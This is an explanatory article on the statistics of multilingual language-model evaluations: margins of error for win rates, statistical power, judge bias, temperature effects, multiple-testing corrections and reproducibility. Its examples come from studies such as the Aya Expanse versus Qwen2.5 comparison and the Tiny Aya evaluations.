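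The 95% confidence interval is d ± 1.96 × SE. This is a special case of the method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which recommends computing the standard error from the per-question differences whenever two models answer the same questions. Here the difference on a prompt is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, but the method also works for rubric scores. A prompt that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and subtracting removes that shared difficulty. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance compared with testing them on separate questions of the same kind.

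Suppose A wins 82 of 250 Yoruba prompts (about 33%), B wins 67 (27%), and the judge calls 101 ties (40%). The difference in win shares, d, is then 0.06, with a standard error of 0.049 and a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.16. A could be clearly better or B slightly better.

In a press release, a developer could report the same verdicts as a win rate of 33% if ties count only toward the total, 53% if each tie counts as half a win, or 55% if ties are dropped. All three conventions are in use, so a win rate means little unless the developer states how ties were treated.

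For the interval around 0.06 to exclude zero, the test needs about 640 prompts. But 640 is too few to plan for. Even if the true difference is exactly 0.06, the estimate will fall below it about half the time, and the interval will then include zero. The chance of detecting a real difference is called *power*, and for a power of 80% the test needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (w + l − d²) / d² ≈ 1,300 prompts

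With 250 prompts, the power is only about 23%. A significant result would also be misleading, because an estimate must exceed 0.095 to be significant, which is more than 1.5 times the true difference.

The table applies the same arithmetic to some of the prompt sets from earlier sections, assuming 40% ties and two models of similar strength.

| Prompts per language | Example | Margin of error | Smallest difference with 80% power |
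|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | WMT25 | ±0.15 | 0.21 |
| 250 | Aya, native | ±0.10 | 0.14 |
| 500 | mArenaHard | ±0.07 | 0.10 |
| 804 | OMGEval | ±0.05 | 0.08 |

Sampling several answers to each prompt also helps. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, about as much as tripling the number of questions would. But an evaluator who treats the 1,980 answers as independent results will get an interval that is far too narrow.

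Many researchers compute intervals by *bootstrapping*, which means redrawing the data at random many times and measuring how much the result varies. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that most bootstrap intervals were too narrow with fewer than 100 items. This matters for human evaluation, since WMT25's raters read answers to only 46 prompts per language.

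### Aya Expanse against Qwen2.5

Kreutzer and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to a published result. The developers of Aya Expanse 8B had compared it with Qwen2.5 7B in the 23 languages of mArenaHard without testing for significance. Kreutzer and colleagues reran the comparison on all 500 prompts per language with GPT-4o as judge. Aya Expanse won by an average of 0.49, but the difference ranged from −0.21 in English, where it lost, to 0.93 in Hebrew.

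They then checked how many prompts each language needed. A few were enough in Hebrew, which makes sense because one of two equally good models would win six prompts in a row only about 3% of the time. In Chinese, 300 prompts were not enough to tell which model was better, and when GPT-4o mini was the judge, even 500 were not enough. The number of prompts a test needs therefore depends on the language and the judge as well as the models.

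The average also hid Qwen2.5's lead on long and mathematical prompts. The mix of prompts can change which model wins. Suppose a model leads by 0.30 on everyday requests and trails by 0.30 on mathematical ones. It wins by 0.18 if mathematics makes up 20% of the test, but loses by 0.06 if it makes up 60%. A developer whose users mostly want advice should weight the categories by how often those users need them, although a category with only 60 prompts has a margin of error of about ±0.20.

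The most damaging discovery came afterwards, and Kreutzer and colleagues report it in an appendix. They had sampled the answers at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and the Aya Expanse developers had used 0.75. Kreutzer and colleagues repeated the test in four languages. These are the win-rate differences in favour of Aya Expanse:

| Language | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.75 | Temperature 1.0 |
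|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Persian | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Japanese | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.43 |
| Portuguese | −0.12 | −0.15 | 0.19 |

Qwen2.5 wrote much worse at the high temperature, so the average of 0.49 is inflated. The winner changes with temperature in Japanese and Portuguese. The Japanese result at temperature 1.0 has a margin of error of about ±0.08, so it is highly significant, but changing one setting moved it by about half a point.

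### Errors that more prompts don't reduce

The standard error measures only the random variation from sampling prompts and answers. It doesn't cover choices the evaluator makes once for the whole test, such as the temperature, the judge and the wording of the judge's instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much uncertainty such choices add. In two applications, safety ratings and the labelling of political texts, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

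Suppose that changing the judge typically shifts d by 0.05, and that the evaluator uses m judges. The full standard error is then

SE = √[(w + l − d²) / n + 0.05² / m]

With the shares from the Yoruba example and one judge, the usual margin of error falls from ±0.10 at 250 prompts to ±0.015 at 10,000, while the full margin falls only from ±0.14 to ±0.10. Adding prompts makes the usual interval miss the true value more often, which Messing found on data from Chatbot Arena. Averaging over several judges shrinks the second term, as long as they aren't all biased in the same direction.

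Arawjo reaches a similar conclusion from simulated judges. Significance tests run directly on a judge's scores produced too many false positives. For scores on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. The judge's remaining bias therefore matters even when agreement is high. Arawjo recommends correcting the result with a random sample of human verdicts, as in the Malay example of the previous section. As a rule of thumb, the correction is worthwhile when the squared correlation between judge and people is at least 0.4, and a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. GPT-4o's agreement with arena voters was 0.28, and a correlation of that size gives a squared correlation of 0.08, which is below the 0.2 cutoff.

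### Averaging over languages

A plain average gives every language equal weight, so a language that one model can't write at all may decide the result. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 3.35 billion parameters that Cohere trained on 70 languages. Early in development, the model had a win rate above 90% against Gemma 3 4B in Welsh simply because it could produce some Welsh. This raised the average but didn't show whether the Welsh was any good.

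If two models tie in nine languages and A wins by 0.90 in a tenth, A's average lead is 0.09. That could be described as a modest lead across ten languages, though speakers of nine of them would notice no difference. It is better to average only over languages that both models support and list the others separately as a difference in coverage. This requires knowing which languages each model supports, but Gemma 3's developers claim more than 140 without naming them all.

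Grouping languages by resource level can also change a ranking. Kreutzer and colleagues regrouped the scores from a leaderboard of European languages that uses mathematics and knowledge questions rather than open prompts. Mixtral 8x7B came second over all languages but fourth in the group with the fewest speakers, while Gemma 7B rose from fifth to third. However, they grouped the languages by number of speakers, which is a poor measure of how much digital text a language has.

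Averaging over translations of the same prompts also adds less precision than it seems to. Miller measured the effect on MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. Accounting for the repetition made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones.

### Many tests and small differences

If two models are equally good in all 23 languages and an evaluator tests each language separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false "significant" difference is 69%, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest protection is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. The organisers of WMT use it for translation systems. With 23 tests, the correction makes each interval about 1.6 times as wide, and detecting a difference of 0.06 takes about 2,500 prompts per language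 instead of 1,300.

*Holm's procedure* gives the same protection but loses less statistical power. The evaluator computes a p-value for each language, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were equally good. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/23, the next below 0.05/22, and so on until one fails. Arawjo recommends other methods that also account for the correlation between tests that share prompts.

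Corrections for multiple testing work only if they include every test. Comparing eight models in pairs in 23 languages requires 644 tests, and about 32 of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance if all the models were equal. The software in *evalci* (2026) therefore corrects over all pairs, including those a developer would rather not report. Choosing one main comparison before testing starts takes no extra work and avoids most of the problem.

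With enough prompts, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. At 5,000 prompts, a difference of 0.03 is clearly distinguishable from zero, but it means only that A wins three more requests in every hundred than it loses, which no ordinary user would notice. Evaluators should therefore decide in advance how large a difference would matter, such as 0.05 or 0.10, and check whether the whole interval lies beyond it.

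The win-rate difference d can also be large when the difference in quality is trivial, because d is 1 even if A's answers are only slightly better every time. Salamanca and colleagues gave three reasons for replacing win rates with rubric scores: win rates lack an absolute standard, small changes in style can flip a verdict, and nobody can tell which qualities decided it.

### How recent reports present their results

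Salamanca and colleagues tested open-ended writing in 66 languages, using machine translations of the Dolly prompts and a newer version of mArenaHard. Every model chose the most probable word at each step. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, instruction following, coherence and fluency, and the researchers converted the average to a percentage. The table gives the mean and, in brackets, the standard deviation across languages.

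| Model | Languages supported | Dolly | mArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 70 | 86.9 (6.2) | 67.4 (6.1) |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 201, with dialects | 81.1 (18.3) | 76.7 (15.5) |
| Gemma 3 4B | over 140 | 77.6 (24.9) | 65.8 (23.2) |
| Qwen3 4B | 119, with dialects | 67.3 (30.2) | 70.1 (28.5) |
| Ministral 3 3B | about 12 | 61.6 (29.7) | 63.7 (24.4) |
| SmolLM3 3B | 6 | 43.5 (25.0) | 31.8 (20.2) |

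Tiny Aya leads on the general prompts, but Qwen3.5 leads by nine points on mArenaHard, which has many questions about code and mathematics. The figures in brackets show how much a model's performance varies across languages, not its margin of error, and Tiny Aya's performance varies far less. The averages cover the 66 languages Tiny Aya was built for, so they are a good guide for someone who needs that range of languages but a poor one for someone who needs only French or Spanish.

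A strong opponent can hide the differences between weaker models. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight small open models with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 498 mArenaHard prompts in each of Arabic, Polish, Ukrainian and Chinese. It used an open judge, Gemma 4 31B, and reported a 95% interval for every result, which is good practice. Tiny Aya won only 5% of the time in Arabic, 3% in Polish and 4% in Ukrainian, and SmolLM3 won 5%, 2% and 2%. Although the intervals are only a few points wide, the test can barely separate these two models, which are more than 35 points apart in the Tiny Aya report. The two studies used different judges and settings, and SmolLM3 reasoned before answering in *JudgeArena*, so the strong opponent may not explain all of the contrast. An opponent of similar strength, or a direct comparison between the two models, would have been more informative.

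Human votes can be too few to compare models reliably. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) reproduces the January 2026 leaderboard of a public arena for Slovene, which drops ties when it computes win rates. GPT-5 Mini has a win rate of 100% from one vote. GPT-5 has 75% from five votes, which must be three wins, a loss and a tie. Gemma 3 12B has 42.6% and the Slovene model Zlatorog has 45.2%, each from over 160 votes and with a margin of error of at least seven points.

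Other developers don't test open-ended writing outside English. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a model for 35 languages, including all 24 official languages of the European Union. Its developers disclose their generation settings and have released their evaluation code, so anyone can repeat their results. However, their multilingual tests consist of multiple-choice questions, school mathematics and translation, and they test instruction following only in English. The results therefore provide no direct evidence of how well the model gives advice in Maltese, for example.

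### What others need to repeat a result

Kreutzer and colleagues end with a checklist for multilingual evaluations, and JudgeArena's software saves much of the same information automatically. For open-ended answers, the essentials are these:

| Publish | Because |
|---|---|
| The exact prompts in every language, and how they were translated | A different translation can change the winner |
| Each model's version, system prompt and temperature | Temperature alone reversed the Japanese result |
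| The judge's dated version and full instructions, the order of the answers, and the number of unreadable replies | GPT-4o mini needed more Chinese prompts than GPT-4o did |
| Wins, losses and ties for every language | Readers can then compute the intervals themselves |
| The languages that each model supports | A language that one model can't write inflates the average |
| All the answers and verdicts | Others can judge the same answers again |

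Developers don't always agree on which settings make a comparison fair. The EuroLLM team ran each model with the settings its own developers recommend, while the Tiny Aya team used the same settings for every model. Both choices are defensible, but the Portuguese and Japanese results above show that they could put different models first.

Repeating a test from complete records can still give different numbers, because companies change hosted models and some calculations vary between runs on the same hardware. The repeated test should reach the same conclusion within its margin of error, but a win rate copied from an old paper is not a reliable comparison for a new one. Some tests can't be repeated at all once a company withdraws the judge. Lushtaku and colleagues note that OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, the original judge for mArenaHard. Saved answers can still be reused after a judge is withdrawn.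 Kreutzer and colleagues published theirs, and JudgeArena now uses the Aya Expanse answers from that release as the standard opponent for the first version of mArenaHard.
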